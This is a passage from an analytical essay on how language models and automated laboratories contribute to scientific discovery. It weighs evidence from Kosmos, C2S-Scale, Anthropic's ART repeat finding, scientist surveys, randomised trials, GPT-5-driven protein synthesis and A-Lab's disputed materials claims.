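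Of the three types of statement, interpretations are the closest to hypotheses, and more than two in five of Kosmos's were wrong. Its 57.9% accuracy rate is imprecise because it comes from 11 correct statements out of 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Interpretations should be somewhat less accurate than analyses, since an interpretation usually depends on several earlier results. If it needs three analyses, each with an independent 85.5% chance of being right, all three will be right only 63% of the time.

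A new hypothesis with a 58% chance of being right can be useful, and many laboratories would be glad of that rate. A polished report is dangerous when it presents interpretations in the same tone as calculations. Edison has also warned that Kosmos tends to pursue findings that are statistically significant but scientifically unimportant, and recommends running it several times on the same question.

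Mitchener and colleagues describe seven discoveries. Three matched results that the scientists who supplied the data had already written up, in unpublished manuscripts or in preprints that Kosmos did not read during the run. In one of them, Kosmos found that humidity during a heating step was the main influence on how well a type of solar cell performed. Like the bacterial tails, these are good tests because the answers were already known from experiments. Kosmos had no access to the researchers' conclusions, but they had collected the data with a question in mind, which makes a finding easier to reach.

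The other four claims were new, and their support comes largely from further data analysis. One is that high levels of SOD2, a protective enzyme, may reduce heart scarring. Kosmos inferred this from genetic variants that affect people's SOD2 levels, much as geneticists do when they look for drug targets.

### Single cells written as sentences

Researchers at Google and Yale University tried a different way of getting data into a language model. *Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes C2S-Scale, a model trained on text and on measurements of gene activity in more than 50 million individual cells. The researchers write each cell as a "sentence" of gene names, ordered from most to least active. If a cell contains 210 RNA copies of the gene CD74, 180 of B2M and 95 of ACTB, its sentence begins "CD74 B2M ACTB". The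 order preserves much of the information, but not the exact counts. The largest version of C2S-Scale has 27 billion parameters and builds on Gemma, Google's family of openly available models.

The researchers wanted drugs that would make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and tumours that display few fragments can escape attack. Interferon, a signalling protein, increases antigen presentation. The team looked for a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal but do little without one.

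They used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings, one based on patients' tumours with some interferon present and the other on isolated cells without it. Between 10% and 30% of the drugs it selected already had support in the literature. One of the others was silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2. The model predicted that it would have a strong effect in the first setting and almost none in the second.

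In the laboratory, the researchers treated human neuroendocrine cells, a type that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together they raised antigen presentation by about 50%.

This hypothesis was more specific than most of the others because it covered when the drug would fail as well as when it would work. A generally toxic or stimulating drug would not have produced the same pattern, so the result is better evidence for the prediction than a single positive reading would have been. However, Google's October 2025 announcement gave laboratory results only for silmitasertib, and the hit rate for the rest of the list cannot be inferred from one success. Greater antigen presentation in a dish also does not mean that a tumour will shrink.

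### 950 agents and a pattern in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that began with raw DNA sequences rather than a disease. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain their reasoning in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Public databases hold billions of protein sequences, mostly from microbes nobody has studied, and double in size every four years. Ordinary software sorts the sequences by features its designers chose in advance, so it misses any other unusual feature. An expert might notice one by reading the DNA, but there is too much of it for any expert to read.

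The team asked Claude to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They found about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

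Yoon and colleagues described a system they named ART, from large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats, in units of about 200 letters. An agent found the repeats while reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, then counted them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The team also traced this behaviour to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

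Anthropic's scientists followed up in the company's new laboratory and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus*, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, so the repeats probably have some function. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on the RNAs, so their main hypothesis, that the RNAs direct the enzyme in some way, is still untested.

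The excitement about ART comes from its similarity to CRISPR. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that CRISPR, too, was at first just an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and according to the company all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That makes ART worth studying, but discovering the repeats was only the first step in developing CRISPR into a gene-editing tool.

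Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says he found the same thing first. His unpublished doctoral work describes these systems, and he had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they had studied the structures since 2022. The resulting doubt appears in the headline of The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

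Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that people contributed more knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. A literature search could not have found his unpublished drafts, so the agents could have searched properly and still concluded that the pattern was new. Outsiders could better judge what happened if Mestre released dated drafts and Anthropic released the full instructions and a record of what the model was trained on.

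The dispute over credit and independence does not make the pattern less real. If Mestre is right, two searches found the same pattern, which suggests that anyone who looks in the right place would notice it. It would also mean that a doctoral researcher could find it without 950 agents, though Mestre also used Claude extensively.

Other scientists quoted by Recul disagree mainly about how much the agents contributed. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, found the work intriguing and worth pursuing. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. The experts made one important choice, to search around reverse transcriptases. Biologists already knew that bacterial versions of these enzymes often sit beside partner genes and unusual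 RNAs, so this was a promising place to search, but nobody had told the agents to look for repeats.

In this case, existing sequencing machines had already produced the data, but attention from people who could recognise an oddity was scarce. Language models can supply much of that attention. People will have to run ordinary experiments to find out what ART does, which is presumably why Anthropic built a laboratory.

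### Hypotheses that nobody tested

Six of the 11 tests of single drugs and liver targets proposed by Co-Scientist succeeded. That is a high rate for biology, but experts chose what to test in each case, so the rate reflects both the system's proposals and the experts' choices. To separate their contributions, a laboratory could test some of the 25 leukaemia candidates that the oncologists rejected, and some drugs that the oncologists had picked without seeing Co-Scientist's list.

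Interpreting this result also requires knowing how often such drugs work anyway. If 10% of comparable drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish, three or more out of five would succeed by chance less than 1% of the time. If 40% did, this would happen 32% of the time. Many cancer drugs slow the growth of many kinds of cancer cell, so the true rate could be as high as 40%. Running the same test on a few dozen randomly chosen cancer drugs would be a cheap way to estimate it.

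Successful projects are also more likely to be published. Scientists had entered 203 research goals into Co-Scientist by February 2025, but the *Nature* paper reports laboratory tests from three areas. Most of the other goals probably never led to an experiment, and some may have led to experiments that failed. Readers can't tell how many failed, so they can't work out how often a laboratory that tries the system will get something useful.

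Protein design shows that better reporting is possible. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, each hypothesis is that a particular new protein will bind to a particular target. Two Claude models had overall hit rates above 20% across 15 targets. Anthropic also reported that hit rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so a laboratory considering the method can see that it often works but sometimes fails completely. Most of the targets were standard ones with published hit rates for comparison.

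Most of the hypotheses in these tests are also simple. Ars Technica describes those in the two *Nature* papers as "this drug will work for that". The model picks one drug from a list of existing ones, and a standard assay can test the choice within days or weeks. Such a hypothesis can be valuable to patients without explaining much, as KIRA6 illustrates. The bacterial tails, the conditional effect of silmitasertib and the repeats in ART are less routine, and they show that language models can sometimes propose a mechanism or identify an anomaly. Laboratories already knew how to make the measurements these required.

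Cell culture is the easiest test these drugs will face. A drug that works in a dish may not reach the tumour or the retina at a sufficient dose, may break down too quickly, or may harm other organs. Binimetinib, one of the drugs in Co-Scientist's results, stops leukaemia cells at 2 nanomolar, but it had already given disappointing results in patients.

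## Surveys and trials with people: where AI saves researchers time

Most scientists who use language models ask them for hypotheses only occasionally. They mainly want help with data, code, reading and writing, and many say this saves them hours every week. Three AI companies published studies of such use in autumn 2026. In two randomised trials, researchers tested whether a model's help or its ideas led to better results.

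### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK with about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of 2,690 specialised models, such as AlphaFold. The team came from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed used AI every day, and those who used it to save time saved nearly seven hours a week on average.

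That average covers only researchers who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, puts them at about three-quarters of respondents. If the others neither gained nor lost time, the average for everyone was about five hours. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that the team recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI.

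Checking the models' output also takes time. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. In biology, checking a prediction about a protein may require making the protein and running the experiment.

DeepTech深科技 reports that researchers spent about a fifth of the time they saved, or roughly an hour and a half a week, on experiments and data collection. So even AI that does no laboratory work can speed it up a little by giving researchers more time for it.

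### Which tasks people use it for

The team used software to pick out the scientific work from the Gemini interactions, removing personal and educational use and keeping only the occupations that do most research. This left about 360,000 interactions, of which about 42% were data analysis and modelling, followed by writing and communication. The specialised models did different work, such as predicting a protein's structure or classifying images, and covered 83% of scientific subfields. The inventory shows that such models exist and that scientists cite them heavily, but not how much time the models save.

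AI helps least with physical tasks. Scientists in many fields spend nearly eight hours a week on experiments and data collection, more than they spend on analysis. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions, used a language model to score how well AI should be able to do each research task. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that scientists used Claude for the highest-scoring fifth of tasks two to four times as much as the time those tasks take would suggest. They hardly used it for the lowest-scoring fifth, which includes most physical work.

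Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated coming up with ideas and collecting data as the most important activities for their results but used Claude little for either. They did use it for data analysis, which accounted for 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of research time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The high rating for ideas counts against the view that hypotheses are the least valuable part of science, though sceptics would expect the high rating for data.

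In OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists and found that 68% of the scientists had used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. That seems to contradict the finding about ideas, but three such messages were enough to count, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. Three messages is about 1% of the roughly 320 that the average scientist sent. Scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question in only 23% of the messages about ideas. More often, they brought their own idea or problem and asked for help with it.

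OpenAI also surveyed 251 of these scientists, who estimated that without AI, work on ideas would take twice as long and coding nearly three times as long. In the 36-month project used earlier to illustrate Amdahl's law, halving the two months spent on hypotheses would save one month.

### What a growing backlog proves

In the Google study, about 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. These answers fit the argument that AI shifts the bottleneck to laboratory work.

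A backlog grows whenever people add hypotheses faster than they test them, even if the new ones are worthless. Suppose a laboratory thinks of ten hypotheses a month, two of them right, and tests five at random. It finds one right hypothesis a month on average. If a language model raises the supply to 50 a month and the laboratory can still test only five, the backlog grows by 45 a month instead of five, however many of the 50 are right. The laboratory still averages one right hypothesis a month if ten of the 50 are right, but only one every five months if two are.

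The laboratory can do better than before only if it can tell which hypotheses to test. With perfect judgement, it would find five correct hypotheses a month in the first case and two in the second. Choosing well therefore matters more when the list is long, and models chose badly in the benchmarks that tested how well they select experiments.

Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that his team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses. He suspects that many are worth considering, since scientists bothered to queue them. That is plausible, but adding a hypothesis to a list takes almost no effort. A better survey would ask scientists to pick a few hypotheses at random from their backlog and say how much they would pay to test each one.

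When the team asked scientists what most limited their research now, 24% named physical experiments and data collection. This was the most common answer, but most scientists named something else, even in the physical sciences and engineering, where the share was 30%. The survey included computer scientists and social scientists, many of whom have no wet lab, so the share among experimental biologists could be much higher.

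The answer "physical experiments and data collection" also combines two of the sceptics' claims. A biologist waiting for a microscope and one who needs a microscope that nobody has invented could both choose it. The survey is therefore decent evidence that testing is slow for many scientists, but it barely helps to estimate how many have no way to observe what they need to.

Nearly half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects, although a majority also said it had broadened research agendas in their field. The first answer is worrying for people who want new techniques. AI can more easily help with projects that already have plenty of data, and a new instrument is valuable partly because it will produce data that do not exist yet.

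All three leaders of the study work at Google or Google DeepMind, and Google sells Gemini. Two months before the study appeared, Google DeepMind had also argued publicly that validation is a bottleneck, so the company had an interest in both main findings. The study's figures on checking are less flattering, which slightly eases the concern about bias. OpenAI and Anthropic also studied their own products. Outsiders can repeat a survey, but they would need the companies' help to repeat the analysis of private conversations.

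### Surveys, logs and trials

A survey can show what scientists believe, including which step frustrates them most, but it is a poor way to measure time saved because respondents have to imagine doing the same work without AI. The answers also vary widely with the sample and the question. Someone who saves 6.9 hours in a 40-hour week gets through about 1.2 times as much work, but the scientists in OpenAI's survey, who had all signed up for a programme offering free access, estimated that AI made them about 1.9 times as productive. In *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper, 许 (2026) reports the doubts of Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who said that people judge their own productivity badly and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it.

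Usage logs don't rely on people's memory. They can show which tasks people bring to a model and how often they ask it to revise or clarify an answer. Liao and colleagues found that people did this after about a third of requests. But a long conversation might mean that the model was useful or that it kept getting things wrong. Logs also don't record what the scientist did next at the bench. Liao says it is still unknown how many of the AI's ideas ended up in finished papers. To protect privacy, the OpenAI team used software to classify the messages and did not read them, so they couldn't check the classifications by hand.

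Only a randomised trial can show directly that AI caused a difference. If people are given the model at random, the two groups should otherwise be similar on average. Researchers can also measure what people achieve instead of asking them. But trials are slow and expensive, so they tend to be small and to test models that are out of date by the time the results appear.

### Beginners in a laboratory

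*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

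The main outcome was whether a participant completed a core set of three biology tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% to succeed with the models and 19% without. At the low success rate seen without the models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

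The other results slightly favour the models. In the cell culture task, keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of participants succeeded with the models and 55% without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a participant with the models was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

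One explanation for the small effect is that lab work depends on tacit skill, which people can't fully put into words. An experienced biologist can see when cells look unhealthy and can handle a flask without letting bacteria in. She probably learned both by watching someone and being corrected. Written answers convey these skills badly, which may be why both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

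But tacit skill doesn't explain all the results. Cell culture depends heavily on it, yet beginners did much better at that task than Hong and colleagues had expected. They did worse at a task involving DNA sequences, for which the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with language models requested materials sooner than the others, but were about as likely to request the right ones. The models' wrong recommendations were failures of ordinary factual knowledge, which better models could fix.

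An expert would have noticed many of those mistakes and known what to ask next, so experts might gain more from the same models. They might also gain less, since they already know how to grow cells. We can't tell from this trial, because it was designed to test whether AI could help untrained people acquire potentially dangerous skills. For the same reason, the researchers kept participants from asking anyone for help, whereas a new student in an ordinary laboratory can ask colleagues.

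The models were also much weaker than today's. Participants had access to GPT-5 only in the last two weeks of the study. Newer systems make fewer mistakes with sequences and laboratory instructions, and people might learn some tacit skill from a model that could process video of their hands as they work.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust surveys. Between weeks two and eight, people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while people with access became less convinced that the models had helped.

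### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports a trial of research ideas in language technology, not natural science. Every idea was for a new way of prompting a language model. Experts wrote some of the ideas, and an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the AI's ideas as more novel and more exciting than the experts'.

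Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. Other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives the average ratings out of 10.

| Rating | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
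|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four ratings. They ended up with lower scores than the human ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The results therefore show that the AI lost its early lead, but they don't establish that people had better ideas.

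The main reason seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work, and often assumed it would. The later reviewers could see the results, along with missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI also proposed some studies that were too expensive to run. Six of its ideas called for people to judge a model's answers, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

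Nobody has run a comparable trial with dozens of ideas in a wet lab, where each might take months instead of 103 hours. The gap there could be larger or smaller, and a current model might do better than one from 2024. The study also found that ratings before the work were mostly a weak guide to ratings afterwards, for both human and AI ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. If the same is true in biology, a laboratory that ranks its backlog by how promising each hypothesis sounds will do little better than one that picks at random.

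## Automated laboratories in operation

Researchers who can't tell which hypotheses in their backlog are good could try to test them all. Automated laboratories, also called self-driving laboratories, make this more realistic because robots run the experiments and software may choose the next one.

Most of these laboratories work as a closed loop. Software chooses the conditions, robots run the experiment, an instrument measures the result, and the software updates its predictions and chooses again. The University of Chicago's *Fully automated lab system learns to grow materials on its own* describes a simple case, in which a machine vaporises a material such as silver, lets it settle as a thin film, measures the film and adjusts the settings for the next one. The system is meant to spare researchers the tedium of adjusting these settings by hand.

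### How software picks the next experiment

Suppose the yeast researcher wants to find the temperature at which her strain grows best, and can test one temperature a night. She scores growth from 0 to 100. So far the strain has scored 30 at 20 °C, 70 at 28 °C and 10 at 40 °C.

A common method for choosing the next temperature is Gaussian process regression, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Before seeing any data, the software here expects a score of 40 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of 30. It assumes that the scores at two temperatures d degrees apart have a correlation of

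exp(−d²/50)

which is 0.92 for temperatures 2 degrees apart and 0.14 for temperatures 10 degrees apart. From the three results, it calculates a prediction for each untested temperature and a standard deviation that shows how uncertain the prediction is.

| Temperature | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Prediction plus twice the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 °C | 64 | 9 | 82 |
| 30 °C | 67 | 11 | 89 |
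| 32 °C | 57 | 19 | 95 |
| 34 °C | 42 | 22 | 86 |

The highest prediction is for 30 °C, but the software ranks temperatures by the last column, so it tests 32 °C. That temperature is further from any tested one and could be much better than predicted. If the software added the uncertainty only once, it would choose 30 °C. If the strain scores 78 at 32 °C, the prediction for 30 °C rises to 79, its uncertainty falls to 3, and the software tests 30 °C next.

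A person could do about as well as this method by looking at a graph. The method is more useful when a recipe has twenty ingredients, because nobody can picture how the result depends on all of them at once. But it can only choose values for variables that someone has already listed, so it would never lead to a step like sequencing the strain's DNA.

### Testing 36,000 recipes for making a protein

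A language model can replace the regression. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robotic laboratories, tried this with cell-free protein synthesis. In this method, technicians break open bacteria and use the extract, which still contains the machinery for making proteins. They add DNA coding for the protein they want, along with amino acids, salts and an energy source. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to find the best mixture without many experiments.

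In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a loop in which GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, usually with 78 recipes per plate and four copies of each. A program rejected any design that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots in Boston mixed the ingredients and generally kept the plates at 30 °C for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so a plate reader could measure how much of it each well contained. GPT-5 then received the readings, wrote notes on them and designed more plates.

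In six months the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made a gram of protein for $422, compared with $698 for a recipe from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Jewett told Scientific American that this was "a pretty big deal" (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*).

It is less clear how much of the saving was due to GPT-5. The costs per litre of mixture can be worked out roughly from Smith and colleagues' figures.

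| | Stanford recipe | Best new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Reagents, per litre | $144 | $79 |
| Bacterial extract and DNA, per litre | $1,532 | $1,204 |
| Total, per litre | $1,676 | $1,283 |
| Protein made, per litre | 2.4 g | 3.04 g |
| Total, per gram of protein | $698 | $422 |

GPT-5 chose the reagents, which account for about $65 of the $393 saved per litre. Most of the rest came from using a sixth less extract and about 40% less DNA than the Stanford recipe. The standard protocol fixed both amounts, and the robots added the same amounts to every well. GPT-5 may still deserve credit for finding reagents that gave a high yield with less extract and DNA. But partway through the project, Ginkgo's staff also switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the extract.

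The largest improvement came in the fourth of six rounds, which introduced the new DNA and extract and also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software and a preprint describing the Stanford recipe. Smith and colleagues compared their results with the published Stanford figures. Running the Stanford recipe on Ginkgo's machines, with the new extract and the same amounts of extract and DNA, would be a fairer test of GPT-5's contribution.

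GPT-5 did propose some good hypotheses. Before it received the preprint, it suggested several ingredients that turned out to be critical to the Stanford recipe, such as cheaper building blocks for RNA. Biochemists had used some of these in earlier mixtures, so the model may have learned about them from papers.

GPT-5 also found that recipes with spermidine, a cheap chemical found in cells, made more protein. In the last round, their median yield was 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for the others. GPT-5 proposed that spermidine stabilises RNA and helps ribosomes work. But the model had selected which recipes contained spermidine, and may have added it mostly to recipes that were already good. Smith and colleagues say that explanations like this need further testing. The robots could help by running the same recipes with and without spermidine, which would take about a day.

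In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored the designs before the laboratory ran them. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling in the two rounds without scoring. These results give little sign that the model could tell which designs were promising, a task on which models also did badly in benchmarks.

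Staff ran the final comparison by hand in 2-millilitre tubes. The screening plates were an imperfect guide to performance in these tubes, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture in a small well. The cheapest recipe made 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 in a plate, the lowest plate yield of the six finalists. The recipe with the highest plate yield was only the fifth cheapest in tubes. Six recipes are too few to estimate the correlation between plate and tube results, and the plate readings varied a lot. Still, a laboratory that tests tens of thousands of recipes in plates could discard many that would have worked well in tubes.

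The recipe may also need adjusting for other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the finalists on twelve, and six had yields high enough to see with a standard laboratory method. A more sensitive test detected nine.

### Recipes for films a few atoms thick

Google has connected Co-Scientist, the system behind the leukaemia and liver hypotheses, to equipment for growing materials. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes work with a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, in which hot vapours react and leave a thin solid film on a surface. The grower has to choose the temperature, gas flows and timing, and settings that work in one reactor often fail in another.

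Co-Scientist adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, with help from Google's reasoning model Gemini 3 Deep Think. The laboratory then grew single layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide, each on the first attempt. Adjusting settings by trial and error can take weeks, so this could save a lot of time. But all three are well-known materials with many published recipes, and a fair comparison would include an experienced grower's first attempts on the same reactor.

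The harder task was to find a safe way to grow an MXene, a material made of very thin layers of a metal carbide or nitride. Chemists usually make MXenes by etching another material with hydrofluoric acid or a similarly hazardous chemical. Co-Scientist proposed safer starting chemicals, and the reactor produced a layered material that resembled the intended titanium carbide in important ways. Schmidgall's team says it needs further experiments to confirm where the atoms are, so it is not yet known whether the recipe worked.

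The same paper reports that Co-Scientist used a small number of experimental images to predict how colonies of engineered bacteria would spread at different doses of a chemical that switches on their added genes. The predictions matched the laboratory's unpublished measurements. If such predictions prove reliable, a laboratory could measure a few doses and skip most of the others.

### A-Lab and the compounds that were already known

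Google's caution about its MXene is sensible, because an earlier automated laboratory became famous for exaggerated claims about its results. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab* put its cost at $2 million and its capacity at up to 200 samples a day. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days.

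The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each one, software trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Other software estimated what the product contained. If the target made up less than half of the product, the system proposed a new recipe based on the reactions it had observed.

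One target was a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. In the first attempts, the ingredients formed two stable intermediate compounds, which left only 8 millielectronvolts of energy per atom to drive the last step. The software switched to a route through a different intermediate, which left 77, and the yield rose by about 70%. Learning from failure in this way accounted for only a small part of A-Lab's results. Of the 36 targets that the corrected paper counts as successes, 30 came from the recipes based on published ones.

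Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They reviewed 36 samples that the original paper classed as full successes, a slightly different set from the 36 in the corrected paper. In 18 of them, the proposed structure fitted the measurements very poorly. In 24, nothing in the data distinguished the predicted compound from a known, disordered version, in which different metals share the same positions at random instead of occupying separate, regularly repeating ones.

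One of these compounds contains lead, tin and antimony. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered versions give nearly identical patterns. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and repeating the measurement would hardly help. Chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s. It is related to Naples yellow, a pigment that Leeman and colleagues say has been repeatedly lost and rediscovered since the ancient Egyptians used it. They count A-lab's result as the latest rediscovery.

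For another compound, Mg₃NiO₄, the X-ray data could distinguish the two versions. Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so an ordered arrangement would produce an extra peak at about 21°. The peak was missing. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggested an ordinary mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The unit is 4.214 Å wide in the first and 4.172 Å in the second, and in a mixture it varies roughly in proportion to the composition. The reported width was 4.203 Å, so the share of nickel among the metal atoms was about

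(4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

or 26%, close to the 25% in the recipe. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material has to check whether known materials explain the data equally well. The A-Lab team had mainly checked whether the data matched the predicted compound.

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained that by "new" they meant new to the laboratory's prediction software, not necessarily to science. They rechecked the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. They could not confirm the other four from X-ray data alone. They also removed one compound that they had mistakenly included in the software's training data. The corrected paper counts a target as made even if its metals are partly disordered. That explains much of the disagreement, though the two teams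 also judge the quality of the fits differently.

Speed makes this kind of mistake more harmful. A-Lab stopped working on a target once its software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product. A false identification would add a wrong result to the list and end the search for a recipe that worked. The software also used its identifications of intermediate compounds to choose later recipes, so an error in these could misdirect further experiments. A faster laboratory with the same X-ray analysis would have produced more of these errors, and sooner.

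A-Lab may not have needed a new way to observe its samples. The extra peak was missing from data it already had, and chemists have standard ways to measure the elements in a sample, though these give only an average if the sample is a mixture. But for the compound with tin and antimony, A-Lab would have needed something other than its X-ray instrument.

### Connecting models to instruments

Before software can run a loop, someone has to connect the instruments, which often come from different manufacturers and use incompatible programs. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic released an early version of the Model Hardware Standard, a shared way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists manufacturing* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the company's first venture into AI for physical machines.

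Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* describes a system in which each instrument has a driver, software that accepts simple commands to read a value, such as the temperature, or to set one. The driver also gives the agent a file listing what the instrument can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. Users can add notes in ordinary language about details usually found in a paper manual or known to experienced technicians. The agent can then operate an instrument it has never used before.

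Agents often take too long to choose each action individually, so they can write a script for the instruments to run. In one test, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked through a camera how the beam had moved, until it had worked out the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command.

Anthropic says that the standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers used it to coordinate a robot arm, a liquid handler, a plate reader and cameras across three computers with incompatible software. They ran experiments on the effects of different doses about three times as fast as before. A laboratory at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia used it to control a microscope set-up that had needed seven separate programs. These early reports come from partners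 that Anthropic chose, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what a typical laboratory should expect.

The standard doesn't work with equipment that lacks a programmable interface. A-Lab once had this problem with a machine that the robots couldn't start until the team attached a fake finger (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

### When people still step in

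Sisson reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container of powder can stop it. The system then alerts a graduate student, who may log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, and his colleagues decide what it should investigate.

In most automated laboratories, robots carry out their movements without checking for errors or correcting them in real time, according to *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026). LIRA adds a camera and a model that interprets both images and text, so the robot can inspect its work and adjust.

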